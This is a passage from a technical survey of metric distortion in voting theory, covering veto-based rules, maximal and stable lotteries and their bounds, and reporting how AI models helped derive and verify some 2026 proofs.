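Kempe and, independently, Munagala and Wang showed that a winner has distortion at most 3 if it passes a certain matching test against every rival. A rule that always picked such a candidate would guarantee distortion at most 3, but neither paper could prove that every election has one. Munagala and Wang's computer search found no counterexample among elections with at most 14 voters and candidates in total, and Kempe's found none with up to seven candidates.

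### Matching voters with first choices

Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah gave the proof in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*, using a stricter condition that is easier to work with. A matching for a candidate w assigns to each voter v a voter M(v), possibly v itself, so that everyone is assigned exactly once and every v ranks w at least as high as M(v)'s first choice. Their rule, Plurality Matching, elects any candidate who has a matching.

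Suppose that w has one, and write t(u) for the first choice of voter u. Then in every consistent metric

1. SC(w) = Σ d(v,w) ≤ Σ d(v, t(M(v))), because each v likes w at least as much as t(M(v)).
2. This is at most Σ [d(v,o) + d(o, t(M(v)))], by the triangle inequality.
3. This equals SC(o) + Σ d(o, t(u)), where the sum now runs over all voters u, because M assigns every voter exactly once.
4. This is at most SC(o) + Σ [d(u,o) + d(u, t(u))], by the triangle inequality again.
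5. This is at most SC(o) + Σ 2 · d(u,o) = 3 · SC(o), because u is at least as close to t(u) as to o.

This completes the proof of the bound of 3. It uses only the voters' first choices and the candidates they like no better than w, and it assumes nothing about which candidate is o. The last step is loose whenever voters are much closer to their first choice than to o, so the ratio can reach 3 only if the voters whose distances matter are nearly as close to o as to their first choice.

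The hard part is to show that some candidate always has a matching. By Hall's theorem, a classic result about matchings, a candidate w has no matching exactly when some group of voters blocks w. A group blocks w if it has more members than the total number of first-place votes for w and the candidates whom at least one member ranks below w. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah suppose that there are elections in which groups block every candidate, and take one with the fewest voters. They carefully pick a candidate with a largest blocking group, then remove the group, the candidate, and everyone whom some member of the group ranks below the candidate. The remaining election is smaller, so it has a candidate whom no group blocks. They then show that no group blocks this candidate in the full election either, which is a contradiction.

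The proof is intricate, and the rule would also be hard to explain to voters. To find a winner, one checks for each candidate whether a matching exists, which a computer can do quickly.

### Plurality Veto

Two years later, Kizilkaya and Kempe introduced a simpler rule in *Plurality Veto* (2022). Each candidate starts with one point per first-place vote. Then each voter in turn, in any order, removes one point from the candidate they like least among those who still have points. The candidate who loses the last point wins.

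In this example with five ballots, the voters take turns in order from 1 to 5. Candidates a and b start with two points each, and c starts with one.

| Voter | Ballot | Strikes a point from | Points left for a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | c | 2, 2, 0 |
| 2 | a, c, b | b | 2, 1, 0 |
| 3 | b, c, a | a | 1, 1, 0 |
| 4 | c, b, a | a | 0, 1, 0 |
| 5 | b, c, a | b | 0, 0, 0 |

Candidate b wins, and the vetoes form a matching for b. Each point represents one voter's first choice, so let M(v) be the voter whose point v struck. Voter 1 struck c's point from voter 4, so M(1) = 4, and voter 1 likes b at least as much as c. Voter 2 struck one of b's points, say the one from voter 3. Voters 3 and 4 struck a's points from voters 1 and 2, and both prefer b to a. Voter 5 struck the last point, which came from voter 5.

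This works in every election. The winner w still has a point whenever a voter is about to strike, so a voter who strikes someone else could have struck w and therefore likes w better than that candidate. There are n points and n vetoes, so the vetoes remove each point exactly once. The vetoes are therefore a matching for w, and by the five lines above, the distortion is at most 3. The same argument shows that a candidate with a matching always exists, which makes the earlier induction unnecessary.

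The drawback is that the winner can depend on the order in which voters take turns. If the voters in the example go in the order 3, 5, 4, 2, 1, then a loses both points, b loses both points, and c wins. Candidate c is still guaranteed a ratio of at most 3, even though only two of the five voters prefer c to b and the two-candidate inequality would allow 4. The ballots are the same in both cases, but the winner depends on which voter cast which ballot, so the rule is not anonymous. Most people would consider that disqualifying in a public election, and Kizilkaya and Kempe themselves later called it a "fatal flaw".

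A smaller oddity is that a candidate with no first-place votes can never win, even if every voter ranks that candidate second. Such a candidate can still have a matching, as b does on the two ballots a > b > c and c > b > a.

### Everyone vetoes at once

Kizilkaya and Kempe (2023), in *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion*, fix both problems by letting all voters veto at the same time. Each candidate again starts with a score equal to their number of first-place votes. From time 0 to time 1, every voter lowers the score of their least-liked remaining candidate at a rate of one point per unit of time. A candidate whose score is zero drops out as soon as some voter ranks them last among the remaining candidates. Whoever is left at time 1 wins, and several candidates may tie.

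On the five ballots, voters 3, 4 and 5 start by lowering a's score, which reaches zero at time 2/3. Voters 3 and 5 then switch to c, whose score voter 1 has been lowering from the start, and it reaches zero at time 7/9. This leaves b as the only winner, and the rule doesn't use an order of voters. The amounts by which voters lower each score still form a matching, now a fractional one, so every winner has distortion at most 3.

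The simultaneous rule treats all voters alike and all candidates alike. Kizilkaya and Kempe prove that it has several other properties usually expected of a voting rule. For example, moving a winner up on a ballot never makes that candidate lose, and if a majority ranks one set of candidates above all others, the winner comes from that set.

It also violates some criteria that sound hard to give up, such as always electing the Condorcet winner when there is one. Take five voters and five candidates, w and four rivals. Voters 1 to 4 each put a different rival first and w second, and voter 5 puts w last. Each rival is ahead of w on exactly two ballots, so w beats all four by 3 to 2. But w has no first-place votes, and voter 5 eliminates w at time 0. This is easy to fix by electing the Condorcet winner if there is one and using the veto rule otherwise. The guarantee remains 3, because a Condorcet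 winner's ratio is at most 3.

The rule can also elect a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same other candidate. Suppose two voters submit the ballots a, b, c, d and d, b, c, a. Candidates a and d start with one point each, and b and c with none. The first voter lowers d's score while the second lowers a's, and both scores reach zero at time 1. Neither voter has acted against b or c by then, so all four candidates tie and c can win, although both voters prefer b to c.

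Kizilkaya and Kempe call this perhaps the most concerning of the violations, but it can only happen under narrow conditions. If everyone prefers b to c, nobody wears down b until c has dropped out. So if b has any first-place votes, c must drop out before time 1, and c can win only if b has none. One could also remove c from the list of winners afterwards, and b would always still be on it. Kizilkaya and Kempe hesitate to do this because it would break a geometric property they value, namely that a candidate who stands between the tied winners is also a winner, in spaces where "between" is meaningful.

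Veto procedures predate metric distortion. In 1981, Hervé Moulin defined the proportional veto core, the set of candidates who survive when any group with a given share of the voters may block the same share of the candidates. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (Peters, 2023) shows that the candidates with a matching are exactly this core once each candidate is copied as many times as they have first-place votes. Older methods for finding a member of the core therefore have distortion 3 too when applied to the copies. Multi-winner STV also works. It elects all but one of the copies from the reversed ballots, and the candidate whose copy remains wins.

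By 2023, a family of deterministic rules had the best possible guarantee, so worst-case distortion could no longer be used to choose among them. The reasons for preferring the simultaneous version to the original, such as anonymity, come from the older tradition of judging rules by a list of desirable properties.

Other papers build on Plurality Veto. A Plurality Veto winner can have a single first-place vote among many voters, and in the model with normalised utilities such a candidate may give the electorate almost no utility. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) therefore removes candidates with few first-place votes before the vetoes begin. For any ε > 0, the resulting rule has metric distortion of at most 9 + ε and utility distortion of order m²/ε, which is the best possible growth in m. *Tree Plurality Veto* (2026) runs the rule on parts of the election to reduce the number of rounds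 and the amount of communication, and *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (2026) uses a continuous veto process for half of its randomised rule.

### More vetoes for minorities

Social cost is a total, so a rule that keeps it low may impose a very bad outcome on a minority if the majority gains enough. Under Plurality Veto, a group needs more than half of the votes to be sure of blocking a candidate whom all its members rank last. *k-Approval Veto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) gives smaller groups more power. Each voter gives a point to each of their k highest-ranked candidates and then has k vetoes instead of one. When k = 1, this is a version of Plurality Veto that allows ties. When k = m, every candidate starts with n points, and the rule selects from Moulin's proportional veto core.

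The extra vetoes help eliminate a candidate whom many voters rank last. Suppose that a share s of the voters ranks x last. If k is less than m, none of these voters approves x, so x has at most (1 − s)n points. Together they have skn vetoes, all of which go to x first. If s is also greater than 1/(k + 1), the vetoes outnumber the points and x is eliminated. Kizilkaya and Kempe prove a more general guarantee, that a group with a share of the voters greater than j/k can block any j candidates whom all its members rank below the rest.

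The price is a higher distortion. It is exactly 2 · min(k + 1, m) − 1. With five candidates:

| k | Distortion | Share of voters that is enough to block a shared last choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | more than 1/2 |
| 2 | 5 | more than 1/3 |
| 3 | 7 | more than 1/4 |
| 4 | 9 | more than 1/5 |
| 5 | 9 | more than 1/5 |

An election with five voters illustrates the bottom of the table. Four voters are located exactly at candidate e and at distance 2 from the other four candidates. They all rank e first, and each ranks a different one of the other candidates last. The fifth voter is at distance 1 from every candidate and ranks e last. With k = 4, each candidate gets a point from every voter except the one who ranks that candidate last, and that voter's four vetoes cancel all four points. No vetoes are left, so all five candidates tie. But e has a social cost of 1, while each of the others has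 a social cost of 4 · 2 + 1 = 9. Plurality Veto elects e, who has four of the five first places.

So a rule that fully protects minorities has the same worst-case distortion as plurality and Borda, 2m − 1. Its high ratio results from a deliberate choice to let one voter in five block a candidate, which is why it isn't as bad a rule as those two.

Kizilkaya and Kempe tested whether additional vetoes help when the measure gives more weight to badly placed voters. If a candidate's cost is the distance of the worst-off voter, the distortion is 3 for every k, which is the best possible, so the additional vetoes gain nothing. If the cost is the median voter's distance, Plurality Veto and Copeland's rule both guarantee 5, the best possible for a deterministic rule, but the distortion is unbounded for k of 2 or more. The rules with more vetoes protect minorities in the sense of the blocking guarantee,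 but none of these distance measures reflects this protection. Kizilkaya and Kempe leave the discrepancy as an open question.

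## Randomised rules and the gap between 2.1126 and 2.1248

No deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3, but randomised rules can. By late 2026 researchers had shown that the best possible guarantee for a randomised rule lies between 2.11264 and 2.1248. For most of the preceding decade, nobody could prove a guarantee below 3 for any randomised rule.

### Random dictatorship

Random dictatorship elects t(u), the first choice of a randomly drawn voter u. The proof of its guarantee uses the information in u's ballot three times.

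1. Voter u is at least as close to t(u) as to o, so d(o, t(u)) ≤ d(u,o) + d(u, t(u)) ≤ 2 · d(u,o).
2. Any other voter v can reach t(u) by way of o, so d(v, t(u)) ≤ d(v,o) + 2 · d(u,o).
3. Voter u needs no detour, since d(u, t(u)) ≤ d(u,o).

Summing over all n voters gives SC(t(u)) ≤ SC(o) + 2(n − 1) · d(u,o). The average of d(u,o) over the random choice of u is SC(o)/n, so the expected social cost is at most (3 − 2/n) · SC(o). Anshelevich and Postl proved this bound, and *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) credits Feldman, Fiat and Golomb with an independent proof.

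The bound is exact. Suppose candidates o and a are two units apart, 99 voters are at o, and one voter is halfway between the candidates and ranks a first. Then SC(o) = 1 and SC(a) = 199. Random dictatorship elects a with probability 1/100, so its expected cost is 0.99 · 1 + 0.01 · 199 = 2.98. Its worst case occurs when voters almost agree, because even a 1 per cent chance of electing a nearly triples the expected cost, whereas deterministic rules have their worst case when voters split evenly.

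### Why 3 was hard to beat

Two large families of rules cannot guarantee anything below 3, and most familiar rules belong to one of them.

One family of rules, which includes random dictatorship, instant runoff and Plurality Veto, always elects somebody's first choice. Suppose 100 voters each have a different favourite and all rank o second. Each voter is at distance 1 from o and from their own favourite, and at distance 3 from everybody else's. Then SC(o) = 100, while each favourite has a social cost of 1 + 99 · 3 = 298. The ratio to SC(o) is therefore 2.98 whichever favourite wins and however the rule picks one.

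The other family consists of rules that use only head-to-head counts, such as Copeland's rule and Borda. Goel and colleagues proved the limit for this family, and an election in which every contest is tied shows why it holds. Suppose there are 100 candidates, and half of the voters rank candidate a first while the other half rank a last. Within each half, the other 99 candidates appear in one order on half of the ballots and in the reverse order on the rest. Every contest ends 50–50 whichever candidate is a, so we can choose a to be a candidate who wins with probability at most 1/100. Now suppose the voters who rank a first are located exactly at a, the other 99 candidates are together two units away, and the remaining voters are halfway between. Each of the 99 then has three times a's total distance from the voters, so the expected ratio is at least 0.01 · 1 + 0.99 · 3 = 2.98.

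A rule with distortion below 3 must therefore sometimes elect a candidate whom nobody ranks first, and it must use more information from the ballots than the head-to-head counts.

### One number per candidate

*Metric Distortion Bounds for Randomized Social Choice* (Charikar and Ramakrishnan, 2021) made the search for such a rule much easier. Normally the adversary picks the distance between every voter and every candidate. The paper showed that, once the ballots and o are fixed, the worst metric depends only on each candidate's distance to o.

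Write x(c) for d(c,o), so that x(o) = 0. The ballots then limit where a voter v can be.

- Suppose v ranks c above c′ although c is farther from o. Going from o to c through v gives x(c) ≤ d(v,o) + d(v,c) ≤ d(v,o) + d(v,c′) ≤ 2 · d(v,o) + x(c′). So d(v,o) is at least half of x(c) − x(c′).
- Suppose v ranks c′ below c. Then d(v,c) ≤ d(v,c′) ≤ d(v,o) + x(c′). So the extra distance d(v,c) − d(v,o) is at most the smallest x among c and all the candidates ranked below c.

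A biased metric turns both limits into equalities. It puts every voter as close to o as the ballots allow, and makes every other candidate as much farther from that voter than o as the ballots allow. Both changes can only raise the ratio, and Charikar and Ramakrishnan prove that the resulting distances still obey the triangle inequality and match the ballots. So a lottery that does well on every biased metric does well on every metric. In the evenly split election with x(a) = 2, the biased metric puts o's supporters at o and a's supporters halfway between o and a, which is the arrangement that gives a ratio of 3.

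### The lower bound of 2.11264

The lower bound needs only the simplest biased metrics, in which one special candidate has x = 0 and all the others have x = 2. Voters who rank the special candidate first are at distance 0 from that candidate and distance 2 from every other candidate. All other voters are at distance 1 from the special candidate and from the candidates they rank above it, and at distance 3 from the candidates they rank below it.

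Charikar and Ramakrishnan construct an election with three candidates. When it is rounded to 100 voters, 47 rank a, c, b; 42 rank b, c, a; and 11 rank c, b, a. Each candidate can be the special one.

| Special candidate | SC(a) | SC(b) | SC(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 53 | 147 | 147 |
| b | 164 | 58 | 142 |
| c | 195 | 205 | 89 |

The ballots are the same in all three rows, so the rule must use the same lottery for each. Candidate c beats both rivals head to head, but electing c for certain gives a ratio of 147/53, or about 2.8, in the row for a. The best lottery elects a with probability about 42 per cent, b with 40 and c with 18. Its ratio is 2.026 in every row, and any other lottery has a higher ratio in at least one of them.

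With more candidates grouped around c, tied among themselves, the lower bound rises to 2.0496 for four candidates, 2.0890 for ten and 2.1104 for a hundred, and approaches 2.11264 as the number grows. These bounds disproved the conjecture that some randomised rule guarantees 2. Pulyassary and Swamy disproved it independently with a bound of 2.0631. For three candidates, Charikar and Ramakrishnan also prove a matching upper bound, so 2.0261 is the best possible guarantee in that case. They conjecture that their lower bounds are exact for every number of candidates.

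### Maximal lotteries

The first rule with metric distortion below 3 used maximal lotteries, which Germain Kreweras had described in 1965. They come from a game in which two players each name a candidate and a randomly drawn voter decides which of the two is better. If there is a Condorcet winner, both players should name that candidate. In a majority cycle, every choice loses to some other choice, so a player has to randomise. A maximal lottery is an equilibrium strategy of this game, so no rival candidate has more than an even chance of beating a candidate drawn from it.

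Let 40 voters rank a, b, c, let 35 rank b, c, a, and let 25 rank c, a, b. Then a beats b by 65 to 35, b beats c by 75 to 25, and c beats a by 60 to 40. The maximal lottery elects a with probability 50 per cent, b with 20 and c with 30. Against a rival who always names a, it wins with probability

0.5 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 0.35 + 0.3 · 0.6 = 0.5,

where a contest between a and itself counts as a coin toss. The same sum for b and for c also gives one half. In a cycle of three, each candidate's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, here 50, 20 and 30. So a is the likeliest winner because b, the candidate whom a beats, has the most lopsided victory.

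Maximal lotteries use only head-to-head counts, so their distortion cannot be below 3. Charikar and colleagues proved that it is exactly 3, with a method that later proofs reuse. Given a threshold t, a candidate c is near if x(c) ≤ t and far otherwise. In a biased metric, voter v's extra distance to c exceeds t exactly when c is far and v ranks every near candidate above c.

- ℓ(t) is the probability that this happens for a random voter and a random draw c from the lottery.
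- r(t) is the share of voters who rank some candidate above another one that is more than t closer to o.

Adding up ℓ(t) over all thresholds gives the lottery's average extra cost compared with o, and adding up r(t) gives twice the average cost of o. So if ℓ(t) ≤ λ · r(t) at every threshold, the distortion is at most 1 + 2λ.

For a maximal lottery, ℓ ≤ r. Let P be the probability that the draw is far.

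1. A near draw beats the whole lottery at most half of the time, and it ties with other near draws on average. So it beats a far draw at most half of the time, and ℓ ≤ P/2.
2. Candidate o also beats the lottery at most half of the time, so the draw beats o at least half of the time.
3. A far draw beats o for at most a share r of the voters, because anyone who ranks a far candidate above o counts towards r.
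4. A near draw beats o with probability at most 1/2 + r. A voter who prefers it to o must either prefer it to an independent far draw, which has probability at most 1/2, or prefer that far draw to o.
5. Together, 1/2 ≤ P · r + (1 − P)(1/2 + r) = 1/2 + r − P/2, so P/2 ≤ r.

With λ = 1, the distortion is at most 3. A second bound, ℓ ≤ 1/2, holds because o is near and beats the draw at most half of the time.

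### From 3 to 2.5

Charikar and colleagues found that a maximal lottery comes close to its worst ratio only when nearly half of the voters are packed tightly around o. In such an election, if far more than half of all voters prefer c to c′, some voter in the cluster does too, so c cannot be much farther from o than c′. Lopsided contests are therefore reliable evidence in exactly the elections where the maximal lottery does badly. Charikar and colleagues mix the lottery with a second rule, RaDiUS, which draws a random voter and elects that voter's favourite within Munagala and Wang's weighted uncovered set, a set that excludes candidates who lose too heavily. A suitable mixture has distortion at most 2.753, the first guarantee below 3 by a constant margin. Mixing the lottery with a simpler rule gives 2√2, or about 2.83.

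That record stood for about three years. In August 2026, Frank (2026), in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*, and Qilin Ye, in *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion*, independently replaced RaDiUS with a lottery based on vetoes and reached a distortion of 2.5. Both start from Kizilkaya and Kempe's simultaneous veto, in which all voters reduce the candidates' scores at once. The new lottery elects each candidate with probability proportional to their average score over the whole process, instead of electing the last survivor.

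On the five ballots from the previous section's veto example, the averages give candidate b a probability of 54.8 per cent, candidate a 26.7 per cent and candidate c 18.5 per cent. Candidate b is the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery elects b for certain. The final rule uses each lottery with probability one half, so it elects b with probability 77.4 per cent.

The proof that this works is short. Fix a threshold, and suppose a far candidate j still has points. Take any voter who ranks every near candidate above j. This voter's least-liked remaining candidate must be far, because j remains and all the near ones rank higher. So the share of such voters is at most the speed at which the far candidates together are losing points. Let z(s) be the far candidates' share of all the original points at time s. Then

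ℓ ≤ 2 ∫ z(s) · (−z′(s)) ds = z(0)².

Here z(0) is the share of voters whose first choice is far. They all rank a far candidate above o, so z(0) ≤ r and ℓ ≤ r². For the maximal lottery, ℓ is at most r and at most 1/2. The fifty-fifty mixture therefore satisfies

ℓ ≤ (r² + min(r, 1/2)) / 2 ≤ (3/4) · r,

and the distortion is at most 1 + 2 · 3/4 = 2.5. The veto lottery is strong when r is small, meaning that most voters roughly agree about who is near o. The maximal lottery is strong when r is large. The bound (3/4) · r is tight at r = 1/2 and at r = 1.

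Frank suggested improving the rule by letting the mixing weight depend on the ballots. Ye proved that this cannot help. In one family of elections, some distances bring the maximal lottery's ratio close to 3 and the veto lottery's close to 2, and other distances that match the same ballots do the reverse. A weight of w on the veto lottery then gives a ratio close to 3 − w under the first distances and close to 2 + w under the second, and the larger of these is at least 2.5 for any w. Changing how the veto scores are averaged over time doesn't help either.

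### Stable lotteries

The next improvements came from changing the game behind maximal lotteries. One player, the defender, draws k candidates independently from a lottery, while the attacker names a single candidate. A random voter then picks a favourite among all k + 1. A stable k-lottery is the defender's best strategy, and the attacker wins against it with probability at most 1/(k + 1). The rule elects a single winner by drawing once from this lottery. With k = 1 the rule is a maximal lottery, and as k grows it approaches random dictatorship.

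Two candidates are enough to show the effect. Let 60 voters prefer a and 40 prefer b.

| Rule | Probability of electing a | Worst ratio on these ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 2.33 |
| Random dictatorship | 60% | 2.20 |
| Stable 2-lottery | 80% | 2.07 |

A maximal lottery elects the majority winner with certainty, even when the majority is slim. Random dictatorship elects the minority's candidate with probability equal to the minority's share of the voters, even when that share is tiny, which is how one voter in a hundred caused the ratio of 2.98. If a share s of the voters prefers a, the stable 2-lottery elects a with probability 3s − 1 when s is between 1/3 and 2/3, and with certainty when s is higher.

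Cai and colleagues proved that the distortion of stable k-lotteries is exactly 1 + 2λ, where

λ = (1 + (k − 1) · (k + 1)^(−1/(k − 1))) / k.

For k = 2 this is (1 + 1 · 3^(−1))/2 = 2/3, so the distortion is 7/3. For k = 3 it is (1 + 2 · 4^(−1/2))/3, which is also 2/3. For k = 4 the distortion is about 2.38, and it rises back towards 3 as k grows.

The worst election for k = 2 shows where the 7/3 comes from. There are many candidates besides o, and the lottery is uniform over them and never elects o. Of 100 voters, 25 rank o first. The other 75 rank o above exactly a third of the others. As an attacker, o wins against two draws with probability 1/4 + 3/4 · (1/3)² = 1/3, which is just what stability allows. Now put the 25 voters at o, two units from everyone else. Put each of the 75 at distance 1 from o and from the candidates they rank higher, and at distance 3 from those they rank lower. Then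 SC(o) = 75, and the lottery's expected cost is

25 · 2 + 75 · (2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 3) = 175,

which is 7/3 times as much. The 25 voters at o do the damage, since they add to the cost of the lottery and nothing to the cost of o. Stability caps the share of voters who rank o above everyone in the lottery at 1/2 for a maximal lottery, but at 1/3 for a stable 2-lottery.

The same voters are the obstacle in the upper-bound proof. The proof cannot bound the lottery's extra distance for each voter separately by 2λ times the voter's distance to o, because that bound fails for a voter at o, whose distance is zero. Cai and colleagues therefore add a correction to each voter's inequality, chosen so that the corrections average to zero over all voters. The correction relies on a property of stable k-lotteries. If k + 1 candidates are drawn from the lottery and a random voter picks a favourite among them,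 the favourite has the same distribution as a single draw. (In the cycle above, with k = 1, candidate a is the favourite with probability 0.25 + 0.13 + 0.12 = 0.5.) For a particular voter the two distributions can differ, and a voter near o tends to pick a candidate nearer to o than an average draw. The correction compares the voter's favourite with a single draw, using a suitable increasing function of x. It is negative for voters at o, where the uncorrected inequality fails.

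A stable 2-lottery can be computed just from how often each candidate is the favourite among any three. Cai and colleagues prove that no rule using only the counts of voters' rankings of three candidates at a time can guarantee distortion below 7/3. The limit is 3 for pairs and 11/5 for four candidates at a time.

A single whole number k is a coarse setting, and *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) makes k random. The attacker faces 1, 2, 9 or 10 draws, with probabilities of about 46, 19, 16 and 19 per cent, and one lottery must be stable on average over these cases. This gives a distortion of at most 2.1441. Shah also proved that no fixed distribution over the number of draws can get below 2.136, and Cai and colleagues credit a later version of the paper with a guarantee of about 2.136.

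Let q be the probability that a voter ranks the attacker's candidate above a random draw from the lottery. The attacker beats k independent draws with probability q^k, and Shah's random number of draws replaces this with a weighted average of such powers. Cai and colleagues generalise further by replacing the power with any continuous function g(q) that never decreases. A g-stable lottery minimises the highest average of g(q) over voters that the attacker can achieve, and this minimum is at most the average of g between 0 and 1.

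The function g sets how much weight each part of a ballot gets. It must be much higher at q = 1 than on average, to limit how many voters can rank o above the whole lottery. But if g is almost zero everywhere else, as q^k is for large k, many voters can rank o above most of the lottery without making it unstable, and these voters also increase the distortion. The best g that Cai and colleagues found rises gradually over the middle ranks and then steeply near 1. Every lottery that is stable for this g has distortion at most 2.1248.

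*Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) still listed 2.1248 as the best upper bound and 2.1126 as the best lower bound in November 2026. A better choice of g can't close this gap of about 0.012, because Cai and colleagues prove that no g-stable lottery gets below 2.1232. Either a different kind of rule does better or some election forces a higher distortion than 2.1126. Cai and colleagues lean towards the second, at least for natural rules. They consider the election behind the lower bound so contrived that they would be surprised if a natural rule matched it exactly.

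### What the AI models contributed

AI models found much of the mathematics in the 2026 results, according to the papers. After a long discussion with Frank about another approach, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested the veto lottery and its combination with maximal lotteries. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 helped with the writing.

Shah credits GPT-5.6 Sol with deriving all the proofs, using research directions, links to the literature and proof strategies that Shah supplied. Shah then verified every detail and simplified the arguments, often with help from the models. In the last step of the bound, a program verifies a set of polynomial inequalities in exact fractions. A numerical search over 6,195 combinations of up to four draw numbers had suggested 1, 2, 9 and 10, but the proof doesn't depend on that search.

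Cai and colleagues say that the main ideas of their analysis came from GPT-5.6 Sol and later from GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model. They first asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the distortion of stable k-lotteries, and it proved the formula above, including the voter-by-voter argument and its correction. They then asked it to generalise from powers to functions g, and it reached 2.236 and, after more prompting, 2.137. The researchers spent several weeks working with the model to understand and simplify the proof. GPT-6 Astra then determined the best possible distortion of g-stable lotteries, about 2.12466, by a long argument with many cases.

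Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote up that last argument as text, without human authorship. GPT-6 Astra also wrote a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and this version places the optimum between 2.12465 and 2.12466. The published 2.1248 is slightly weaker because the researchers, again with AI help, gave up a little precision to get a proof that people can follow. In that proof, a readable argument reduces all elections to a list of inequalities, and a short program checks that the chosen functions satisfy them.

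### How little randomness is enough

All these lotteries can spread their probability over many candidates, including some whom most voters find unacceptable, which makes them hard to explain and to audit. Researchers studying *bounded randomness* ask whether a rule can still achieve distortion below 3 when it randomises over only a few candidates. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) proves that a uniform draw from a list of constant length is enough, and conjectures that a fair coin toss between two candidates is too.

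Jianhao Jia and Bo Peng got the list down to 164 places, with repeats allowed, by compressing the rule with distortion 2.5. *Robust Lottery Compression for Metric Voting* (2026) points out that the veto lottery can give a small probability to a candidate with an enormous ratio, and a short list that happens to include this candidate gives them too much weight. The remedy is to discard the probability that comes from candidates whose points run out early. A candidate who lasts until time τ of the veto process has a ratio of at most 1 + 2/τ, which is 3 for one who lasts to the end and 21 for one who lasts a tenth of the way.

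In November 2026, Seddighin and Seddighin proved that two candidates suffice if their probabilities may be unequal. One case has a simple formula. Suppose a share f of the voters ranks b first, and let a be the winner of a veto process in which everyone vetoes but only the other voters' first choices supply points. Candidate b can be much worse than o only if b's own supporters are far from o, and a can be much worse only if the other voters are. No single metric makes both of them as bad as possible, so a lottery with suitable odds has distortion at most

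3 − 2f² / (1 − f + f²).

If half of the voters rank b first, the rule elects b with probability 2/3 and a with probability 1/3, and the bound is 7/3. The bound rises to 2.85 if a quarter of the voters rank b first, and to 2.98 if a tenth do.

For elections without a popular candidate, the proof gives a bound of only 3 − ε, where ε is too small to matter in practice. Bringing 1/ε down to 1 takes about four thousand successive natural logarithms. Seddighin and Seddighin did not try to optimise ε, and the conjecture about a fair coin toss is still open.

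A lottery over two candidates cannot guarantee a distortion below 7/3, however. Suppose a share β of the voters prefers some third candidate c to both candidates in the lottery. Suppose also that every voter is at distance 1 from c and from the candidates they rank above c, and at distance 3 from those they rank below c. The average distance to c is 1. Voters in the share β are at distance 3 from whoever wins, and every other voter is at distance at least 1, so the lottery's average distance is at least 3β + (1 − β) = 1 + 2β. In some elections, every pair of candidates has a third whom nearly two thirds of the voters prefer to both. As that share approaches two thirds, the bound approaches 1 + 2 · 2/3 = 7/3. A guarantee of 2.1248 therefore requires lotteries over at least three candidates.

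## Guarantees when the ballots or the number of winners change

The bound of 3 for deterministic rules and the range from 2.1126 to 2.1248 for randomised ones assume that each voter submits only a full ranking of the candidates and that one candidate wins. The best possible guarantee changes if voters report less or more, and the size of the change measures how much that information matters.

### Majority results and vote counts

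Copeland's rule uses only the majority relation, which records who wins each head-to-head contest but not by how much. Its guarantee is 5, and no deterministic rule using only this information has a better one. Frank and Lederer prove that for such rules the earlier bound, 1 plus 2 for every majority step from the winner to o, is exact, because the worst case covers all margins consistent with the majority relation. In a majority cycle of three candidates, each candidate is two steps from the one who beats them, so the bound is 5 whoever wins.

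For a lottery, the same holds with the average number of steps, and Frank and Lederer use this to show that the best possible guarantee is 4. The rule that achieves it is a maximal lottery for a simpler game, in which two players each name a candidate and the player whose candidate has a majority over the other wins, whatever the margin. When three candidates form a majority cycle, this rule gives each a probability of one third, while the ordinary maximal lottery's probabilities depend on the margins.

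The proof uses an older theorem that every candidate this lottery can elect is at most two steps from every other candidate. Since the lottery is an equilibrium strategy, o beats the drawn candidate with probability at most 1/2. The drawn candidate is therefore two steps from o at most half of the time, and at most one step otherwise. The average number of steps is at most 3/2, which gives the bound 1 + 2 · 3/2 = 4.

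The lower bound comes from an example with an odd number m of candidates in a circle, where each beats the next (m − 1)/2. For any lottery over these candidates, there is some candidate whose average distance from the drawn winner is at least 3/2 − 3/(2m) steps, so the distortion is at least 4 − 3/m. This bound is 3 for three candidates, 3.4 for five and 3.67 for nine.

A rule can also have a distortion guarantee with fewer contests. *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* (Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos, 2021) studies a knockout tournament, in which m − 1 majority contests decide the winner. With 16 candidates the tournament has four rounds, so a chain of at most four victories leads from the winner to any other candidate, and the distortion is at most 1 + 2 · 4 = 9. In general it is of order log m. The knockout needs 15 contests for 16 candidates, while Copeland's rule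 needs 120 for its guarantee of 5. With fewer than m − 1 contests no guarantee is possible, even for a lottery, because the candidates then fall into two groups with no contest between them, and all the voters may be located at the group that the rule did not choose.

Pairwise vote counts give the margin of each contest as well as its winner. With these counts, maximal lotteries guarantee a distortion of at most 3, the best any lottery can do with them. The best guarantee for deterministic rules is still unknown. Munagala and Wang's upper bound of 2 + √5, about 4.236, was the best until *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (Charikar, Tan and colleagues, 2025) lowered it to 3.9312 and raised the lower bound from 3 to 3.1128. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (Lin and Wang, 2026) then narrowed the range to between 3.1828 and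 1 + 2√2, about 3.8284.

Their rule starts from the two-candidate inequality, which can be rewritten as

SC(w) ≤ (1 + 2 · (share preferring o to w) / (share preferring w to o)) · SC(o).

If the share of voters who prefer o to w is at most λ times the share who prefer w to o, then w's social cost is at most 1 + 2λ times o's. Otherwise, there must be a third candidate k such that the share preferring k to o is at least 1/λ times the share preferring o to w. There must also be a path of candidates from w to k in which, for each step from x to y, the share preferring y to w is at most λ times the share preferring x to k.

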